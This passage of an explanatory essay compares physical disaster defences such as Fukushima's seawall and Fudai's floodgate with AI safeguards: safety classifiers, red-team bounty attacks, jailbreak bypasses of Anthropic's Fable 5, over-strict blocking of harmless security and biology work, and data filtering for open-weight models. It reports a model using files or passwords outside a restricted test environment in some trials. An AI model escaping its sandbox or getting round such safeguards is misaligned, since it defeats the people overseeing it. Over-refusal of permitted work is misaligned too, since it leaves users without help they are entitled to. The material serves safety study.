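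In the High Court's account of the June 2008 meeting, the executive asked about the estimate's reliability, the permits for a breakwater and the protection of equipment, but not about the price. This is only weak evidence that price did not matter, because the court was mainly examining what he could have foreseen. The government's inquiry after the accident reported a rough estimate that the breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build.

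Whether the breakwater was worth its cost depended almost entirely on the probability of a large wave. In 2022 a court put TEPCO's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. A 2004 study for TEPCO had put the chance of a ten-metre wave at slightly below one in 100,000 a year. At that rate, and if every such wave caused an accident of this size, the expected loss over 30 years would be about 4 billion yen, less than the cost of the breakwater. A second study, which TEPCO received only after the disaster, put the chance about ten times higher. That would raise the expected loss to 40 billion yen, and the breakwater might roughly pay for itself. At the panel's 6 per cent, the expected loss would be 800 billion yen, though not every such earthquake would send the largest possible wave to Fukushima.

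A shutdown would have been far more expensive. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Daini, supplied about 23 per cent of the electricity TEPCO's customers used, or about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fuel for other power stations cost 6 to 11 yen more per kilowatt-hour, so replacing that output would have cost about 400 billion to 700 billion yen a year. A shutdown would have been worth that expense only if the chance of an accident had been about 3 to 5 per cent a year.

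The executive probably deferred the wall mainly because he doubted the estimate, but the expense and difficulty of acting on it made him want more proof. Japan Atomic Power, a neighbouring company, faced the same doubt but improved the protection at its Tokai Daini plant without settling the scientific argument. By September 2009 it had built an embankment from soil left over from other groundwork and fitted flood doors. The embankment was lower than the worst estimate for that site, and the High Court considered the doors inadequate, but the plant was better protected than before.

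### What the courts decided

A 2012 parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made because TEPCO and its regulators had known of the danger and not acted. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court took a similar view of TEPCO's management and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court held that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and that a nuclear operator must guard even against remote possibilities.

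The High Court reversed this in 2025. It found that TEPCO could not realistically have finished the works by March 2011, so only a shutdown would have prevented the accident. It held that the executives did not have strong enough evidence to justify a shutdown to customers, local governments and regulators. The shareholders who had sued said they would appeal (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025).

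The court also reasoned that if the danger had been clear enough to require a wall, it would have been too great to keep the reactors running while workers built one. But the cost test can justify a wall without justifying a shutdown. If the chance of an accident was one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss was 13 billion yen a year. A wall costing 40 billion yen would be worth building, but a shutdown costing at least 400 billion yen a year would not be worthwhile. The court was deciding whether the executives owed damages, and its ruling does not settle whether starting the wall in 2008 would have been wise.

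In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former executives (*業務上過失致死傷被告事件*, 2025). In a separate opinion, Justice Koichi Kusano argued that TEPCO should have reported the 2008 estimate promptly. The government could then have ordered protective work, and the reactors might have been shut when the tsunami came, because each had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months. TEPCO reported the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

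Even a finished wall might have failed. In the 2008 calculation, the sea came in around the northern and southern ends of the site and reached only 9.3 metres directly in front of reactors 1 to 4, just below ground level. In 2011 the tsunami flooded the whole area around the main buildings. A wall built only where the calculation showed flooding could have left the front open.

Courts have repeatedly doubted that stricter regulation would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled 3 to 1 in June 2022 that the state was not liable, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court also found the state not liable, but ordered TEPCO to pay some of the evacuees about 90 million yen (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). Such awards don't settle whether TEPCO should have built the wall, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for this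 kind of damage even if it was not at fault.

The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, did not need a wall added later. Its designers had put it on ground nearly 15 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, so the main site stayed dry by less than a metre. TEPCO could not copy this once it had built Fukushima Daiichi on lower ground.

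### Why Fudai alone would mislead

| | Fudai | Taro | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 | Tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 | Assessment of 2002, estimate of 15.7 metres in 2008 |
| Cost | 3.56 billion yen | Not known | Tens of billions of yen for a breakwater |
| Objection | Too big, and took private land | Little on record | Evidence too uncertain |
| Decision | Build to 15.5 metres | Build to 10 metres | Study for about three years |
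| Outcome in 2011 | Overtopped, little damage behind the gate, one missing | Overtopped, about 180 dead or missing | Site flooded, three reactors melted down |

Fudai became famous because its gate worked, so its story is weak evidence that critics of expensive defences are usually wrong. The region had 300 kilometres of coastal dikes, and the tsunami destroyed 300 billion yen's worth of them, according to *Knowledge Note 1-1* from GFDRR, a World Bank disaster programme. At Kamaishi it broke a breakwater that had cost $1.6 billion and held the Guinness record for size. Before 2011, reputation was also a poor guide to which defences would work, since experts had admired Taro's wall while Fudai's own council had doubted the gate.

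The outcome also depended on the height of the waves. If they had reached only nine metres, Taro's wall would have stopped them and the top five metres of Fudai's gate would still look like a waste of money. If they had reached 30 metres at Fudai, the gate might have protected the village no better than Taro's wall protected the town.

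## Safety classifiers around a deployed AI model

AI developers also add safety layers to systems they have already built. The best documented is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Fudai's floodgate stood for 27 years before the 2011 tsunami tested it, whereas a classifier on a popular service checks millions of requests a day, so its developer can soon measure how often it blocks harmless work. The harm it prevents is much harder to measure, because it guards mainly against rare disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make.

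### Training a model to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. This text covers chemistry, virology and computer security, so the model picks up some knowledge that could help a person build a weapon. Further training on good answers turns it into a useful assistant, and refusal training teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Refusal training is a built-in safety measure because it changes how the model behaves. But the knowledge stays in the model, and an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak, can sometimes get it out.

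Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested how well refusal training works without other safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, assembled 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts on questions about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 14 per cent of them with refusal training alone, and more than 95 per cent when classifiers were added. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training, so the 14 per cent applies to skilled attacks and is a poor guide to how often Claude refuses a plainly worded dangerous request.

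A developer can also retrain a separate classifier for a new danger without changing the main model, and can make the classifier stricter or more lenient by adjusting a single threshold.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a student asks Claude why two household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed. In the 2025 design, an input classifier reads the whole prompt and scores it. The system blocks any prompt that scores above the threshold, but this one should pass easily.

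The main model then starts to write, though its refusal training may lead it to decline. After every token, an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there. The classifier has to judge early because the system can't take back words that the student has already read.

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan also describes more powerful classifiers that run offline after a conversation, to find jailbreaks that the live checks missed. They can be slower because nobody is waiting for them. Monitoring stored conversations can also reveal misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests, but it reduces users' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a 30-day retention period for data from two of Anthropic's 2026 models, which Anthropic justifies partly by the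 need to catch such misuse.

### From written rules to training examples

Training a classifier takes many labelled examples of dangerous and harmless conversations, and few real ones exist. Anthropic's researchers generated synthetic examples from a list of rules in ordinary English, which they call a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons permit topics such as common medicines, household chemicals and high-school chemistry, but restrict topics such as obtaining and purifying controlled chemicals.

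The researchers gave these rules to a model without refusal training, which wrote requests on both kinds of topic and then answered them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones, applying known jailbreak techniques, and having a model invent further attacks. They trained the classifiers on the resulting examples and on harmless text from contractors.

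The permitted topics matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier whose training examples mention chemicals only in dangerous contexts could learn to block anything about chemistry. Written rules also make corrections fairly quick, since the developer can edit a rule, generate new examples and retrain. But the examples are limited to what the people writing the rules thought of and what the models could generate, so the researchers also paid people to attack the classifiers.

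### A strong filter that was too strict to use

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all or nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was the right target, because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to build such a weapon.

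The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and sent in 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No tester got more than six answers in full detail, even across several reports. One report had seemed to succeed, but only because the engineers had connected the output classifier incorrectly, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The plates at Fermi 1 also had a fault in how they were fitted.

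The researchers used the best tester's result to estimate the protection over a long task. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. This assumes the steps are independent, which they are not when the attacker has a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak is dangerous because a method that defeats the classifier at the first step will probably defeat it at the other nine.

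The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which made it far too strict to use. The researchers then built a milder version for chemical weapons, which refused an extra 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could be from 0.2 to 0.55 per cent. This version also added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. A similar version that covered the testers' broader set of weapons refused about 1.74 per cent of conversations.

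On a sample of the testers' old attacks, refusal training cut the success rate from about 16 to 14 per cent, an input classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent. A quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier also got past the output classifier. These figures are impressive, but the testers had designed the attacks for the earlier prototype. The 2025 paper's best evidence that the filters were strong therefore came from a prototype that was impractical to use. Its human testers had not attacked the later version, which the paper showed to be practical.

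### A small rate and ten million requests

Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests a day. A false-refusal rate of 0.38 per cent would block 38,000 of them, and a rate of 0.05 per cent would block 5,000. If 100 dangerous requests also arrive and the classifier stops 95, about 98 per cent of blocked requests are harmless even at the lower rate. People who judge the classifier by the blocked requests they hear about will think it useless, although it stops nearly all the dangerous ones.

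The cost test also includes false refusals. Suppose each one costs the user ten cents in lost time, the disaster would do $10 billion of harm, and the classifier would prevent half of that. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, false refusals cost about $180,000 a year, and the classifier is worth having if the yearly chance of disaster is above about one in 27,000. At the prototype's 44 per cent, they cost about $160 million a year, and the chance must be above 3 per cent. Reducing false refusals can therefore strengthen the case for the classifier as much as evidence of greater danger can.

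An average false-refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly the refusals are spread across users. If 10,000 of the ten million requests are about professional biology, and half of the 5,000 false refusals fall on them, a quarter of the biologists' requests are wrongly refused while almost everyone else notices nothing. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with false refusals rising more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

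### From Opus 4 to a cheaper check

Anthropic first deployed these classifiers under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of precautions for models that might help people cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared them while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. They were ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The classifiers were add-ons, but Anthropic had planned for them before release, whereas the Windscale engineers had not planned ahead for their filters.

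In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that generation of classifiers further and found ways past it that worked because it judged requests and answers separately. They replaced the two checks with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This was stronger but needed 50% more computation. To save money, they added a small classifier that examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier.

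In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing. In the paper's example, a probe needs roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a small separate model. The first check sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic on to the second stage.

The table compares the four versions. A serious bypass is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

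| Version | Computation (first version = 100) | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check of the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small check first, better check second | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and classifier second | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

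The clearest gain is the fall in computation. If the first version added about 24 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, as the one in the 2025 paper did, the last would add less than 1 per cent. Refusals improved less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but by their own measurements the older design's rate had already fallen to 0.073 per cent, and the two versions in between had lower rates than the final one.

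There is good evidence that the new design is harder to bypass than the old one, but the evidence for the final version is thin. The three newer versions together had eight serious bypasses in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. The final version had one in 198,000. At the old rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. However, they spent 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

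When a check that uses little compute decides which exchanges reach a better one, the system stops only the exchanges that both flag, so the first check does not add protection as an independent layer would. If the first flags 98 per cent of dangerous exchanges and the second confirms 95 per cent of those, the system stops only 93 per cent, less than the second would have stopped alone. The final version's strength came from its second stage, which averages the scores of the probe and the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that the pair stopped more attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers that used more compute.

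OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses two stages for biological risk. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the biology conversations. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, and it does not require anyone to predict what the next attack will look like. But OpenAI's second stage then has to examine harmless biology conversations too, such as students' homework questions, and in both designs the second stage examines only what the first passes on.

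### What outside testers found

Determined people have got past these layers. Expert testers outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that internal and external testers found its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

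An attacker who bypasses the classifiers can still get worse answers than someone using an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a set of hard science questions that Claude Opus 4 normally answered with 74 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 49 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

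The importance of a bypass also depends on what else the attacker could use. Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

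Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the bypass itself did almost no harm, and the response to it caused nearly all the disruption. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time but also raises more false alarms in routine programming. The company says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It also concedes that making any model fully resistant is "probably impossible".

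### Complaints about a wide margin

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict. They block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead (at launch, the older Opus 4.8). This makes mistaken blocks less of a problem, because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

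At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05 per cent, because one session may contain many requests. If each of 20 requests in a session has a 0.25 per cent chance of triggering a classifier, about 5 per cent of such sessions will have at least one interruption.

Security researchers had much more trouble than the average user. Valentina Palmiotti, IBM's head of offensive security research, complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that just asking for secure code set off the safeguards. An anonymous tester, seconds0, gave the model 120 exam questions and published harmless ones that it had blocked, including one about how the body recovers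 after hard exercise. A block appeared as an error in the tester's programming tool, and one error could halt a team of AI agents.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that critics should compare Fable with the older model, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the unguarded one. Without Fable, users would have had the older model all the time instead of being sent back to it 5 per cent of the time (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This answer is strong for most users but weaker for someone like Palmiotti, who may get the older model for most of the work she wanted the new one for. Even so, the strict filter leaves her no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing.

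Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that the security and biology filters, though frustrating, are consistent with Anthropic's stated aims and notify users when they trigger. It objects more strongly to hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI models, which Anthropic had said it imposed out of concern about speeding up AI development. Users who cannot see a restriction cannot report a false refusal or know that an answer is worse than it might have been, so hidden limits also make the drawbacks of the safety layer harder to measure.

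Anthropic began with a crude classifier that blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The engineers at Windscale resented the filters for holding up their work, whereas the crude classifier let Anthropic release its model sooner. Commercial pressure therefore favoured adding the layer, and users bore the burden of its broad blocking.

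### Loosening the filter

Anthropic rewrote the biology rules over several weeks, generated new examples and retrained the classifier. With the August 2026 update, biology-related requests fell back to a less capable model about 85 per cent less often, although Fable still diverted professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

The next model, Fable 5.1, allowed an unusually direct measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, any consistent difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. Nobody could compare a Windscale Pile with and without its filters. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to security.

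paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the fallback model that takes over when a classifier fires. That would be a side effect of the kind that the designers at Fermi 1 overlooked, because the safeguard would sometimes be handing the work to a model that is easier to attack.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. In early trials it blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、最上位AI「Fable 5.2」公開 料金2割下げ 攻撃用途は審査制の「Mythos」に* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, describes the 55 per cent as a fall in wrongly blocked safe prompts. The two descriptions are not equivalent because a count of all blocks includes correct ones, though most blocks are probably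 false alarms.

Fewer blocks can mean that a classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more lenient. An outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through to tell which. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier in the August update still generally triggered on harmful content, but gave no figure. The 85 per cent therefore shows that the layer interferes less with users, but not whether it became weaker.

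Whether the remaining drawbacks are justified depends on how much the model could help an attacker. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the newest model has not reached the company's second, higher threshold for biological danger. In one exercise with teams of specialists, no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, while the equivalent figure for another recent Claude model was 8.4 days. If that trend continues, the same classifier will prevent more harm with each new model.

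### Harms outside the filter

Classifiers catch only the kinds of content their developers trained them to recognise, much as the Windscale filters caught dust and let iodine vapour through. Anthropic said its ASL-3 safeguards of 2025 did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, questions about single, widely available facts, or harms unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It left fraud and harassment, for example, to refusal training and other safeguards. By 2026 the company had added classifiers for cybersecurity, but each new subject needs its own rules and produces its own false refusals.

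A filter for dangerous requests also offers little protection when the request is harmless but the model misbehaves. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 would break out of a restricted computing environment that testers had deliberately left weak. In about 3 per cent of more than 1,800 trials, the model used files or passwords from outside the environment, which a check for weapons chemistry is not designed to detect.

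Vetted organisations use Mythos without some of the blocks, so in their case protection depends on Anthropic's choice of customers and on monitoring. The classifiers would also do nothing against a thief who copied the model's parameters and ran them on other computers, so ASL-3 includes separate security measures against theft. Developers who publish their models' parameters cannot rely on such classifiers, because users can run the model without them.

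## Open-weight models: filtering the training data or adding refusals afterwards

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, but the download doesn't include the developer's own classifiers. If the developer publishes a classifier alongside the parameters, users can leave it switched off without the developer knowing.

Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so it stays in place when the model is downloaded, but users can undo it by training the model further. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. The UK's AI Security Institute says such protections are often easy to undo, though the effort varies (UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026)).

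One person who removes the safeguards can publish the altered model for everyone else. If 1,000 skilled people download a model and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing this, someone almost certainly will. Even if each has only a 0.01 per cent chance, the chance that at least one does it is about 10 per cent. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most capable and determined users. When it fails, the developer cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

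### Removing the material first

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. They worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

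The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest and removed those it scored as risky. Because the classifier checked so few documents, the process added only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training.

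A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A milder version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, which uses a smaller set of high-quality text, and removed about 5 per cent of that set.

The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice exam on harmless facts from fields close to biological weapons. A model could score 46 per cent just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version that never showed the model the choices side by side. Random guessing would give a score of about 25 per cent on either version.

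| Model | Multiple choice | Harder version | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the stricter filter removed only about 42 per cent of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, though some of what remained may have been test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology.

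Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability, but the models were weak. The unfiltered model scored 45 per cent on a broad exam of school and university subjects. A filter could remove knowledge that a professional virologist needs without affecting a model's score on such an exam.

### How long the filter held

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model so that its internal processing goes wrong on a dangerous topic. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

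Earlier safeguards added after the original training had failed within a few hundred steps of hostile further training, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics. Even further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove a late-added safeguard by accident.

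300 million tokens is still only about one part in 1,800 of the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining the text to be harder. The harmless exam and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, the filter's durability depends mostly on how scarce that text is, and anyone who published such a collection would remove most of the obstacle for everyone else.

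Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on data that excluded viral proteins. The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But training on the removed data restored the lost ability, for about $80 of computing at most. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports rapid recovery in some cases, and suggests that the filtered models may already contain some of the excluded knowledge.

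### Reading what it never learned

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary.

The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That reply is fair for a weak model but less convincing for a current one, which can search the web, combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

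Circuit breaking partly closed this gap by making the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the information.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small set of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive. It may also need some exposure to abuse to recognise and avoid it.

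### Does it work in larger models?

Other teams have confirmed that filtering reduces the targeted knowledge, though by varying amounts. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Their model's margin over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities.

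*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computation.

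Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect as models grew, as did Maiwald and colleagues. Their results differ on how durable that effect was. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the lost ability in the medical experiments, but a greater share in the protein experiments. Neither team tested models close to the size of the leading ones, so it is still uncertain how long the effect of filtering would last in those.

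Another worry is that filters will miss some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Jones and Anil, 2025) argues that labelling text accurately is expensive at scale, and that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still make a good filter if it removed text more readily and the model had enough training, but this means removing more harmless text.

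### What developers say they filter

OpenAI says it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters from GPT-4o, one of its closed models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other large developers, including Google and Meta, had also mentioned filtering harmful content, but none of them had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

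Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims. Those motives could explain why companies don't disclose their training text as a whole, but a developer could publish test results for its filter without revealing much about the text.

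The lack of detail matters because, according to UK AISI, some developers have cited filtering as a reason their models are safe to publish. The makers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left large groups of viruses or viral proteins out of the training data. The protein experiments suggest that such filtering makes misuse less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) is more cautious, calling the filtering of training data "an active research question rather than an established solution". Before releasing its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, the company trained them further to see how dangerous a user could make them, and concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This test is sensible for one release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series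 of small increases in risk could pass every time.

### Built in, but still one layer

Filtering the training data is built-in safety, because the model learns less that is dangerous. Refusal training is also built in, but it leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where further training can uncover it. For an open-weight model, how much of this knowledge remains matters more than whether a safeguard is inside or outside the model.

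Even so, filtering protects against only some dangers, as air cooling did at Windscale. It removes stored knowledge but leaves the model able to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues got the best protection across different attacks by adding circuit breaking to a filtered model, so the late safeguard still helped when the early one was in place.

Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model whose filter removed individual words and phrases refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in false refusals. The model whose filter removed whole documents learned the task badly and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Judging the filter only by what it removed would have missed this effect.

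An extra safeguard may also work better during training than afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered the text and then, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much further training as undoing the filter alone. When a suppression method was instead applied to the filtered model after training, undoing it took only 47 per cent more further training than undoing the filter alone.

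The twentyfold gain only raised the training required from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, which is still a tiny amount. Early additions don't always help either. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into the training text, the filtered models' scores often rose.

### Before training and after release

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, filtering the training data adds 1 per cent, and the filter would prevent an expected $20 million of harm. Filtering before training costs $1 million, well below the expected harm it prevents. If the developer decides to filter only after the model is finished, it must filter the data and train again, which costs $101 million, more than the filter is worth. Refusal training is still affordable at that point, which helps to explain why developers rely on it, but it is much easier to undo than filtering.

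After release, the developer can train a replacement on filtered data, but people who want the dangerous knowledge can keep the old copy. Filtering then costs as much as it would have before release and prevents far less misuse. When it was too late to put filters at the base of the Windscale chimney, the builders could still put them at the top, but an open-weight developer has no equivalent option after release.

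When a model stays on the company's own computers, a safeguard added after training is easier to maintain than a filter on the training data. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks. If it had filtered out too much biology before training, it would have had to teach the model the missing material, and every biologist would have had a weaker model in the meantime.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, and training a second large model for vetted scientists would be too expensive. Anthropic and its research partner AE Studio instead tested a method that directs knowledge of each dangerous subject into its own removable part of the model during training. Deleting the virology part worked about as well as filtering out virology, and was about as hard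 to undo with further training. In principle, a developer could publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for vetted users.

The tests used models with up to five billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models. A developer would have to plan for it before training began. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either method to separate them.

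## Grok's image tool, 2026: safeguards tightened after the harm

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, an AI chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the people appeared to be children. Grok made the images and posted them publicly. xAI, the company behind Grok, ran the image tool as an online service, so it could tighten the safeguards at any time, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. xAI made its main change to the safeguards on 14 January 2026, more than two weeks after the requests began.

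Elon Musk led xAI, which had merged with X in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

### An image editor inside a social network

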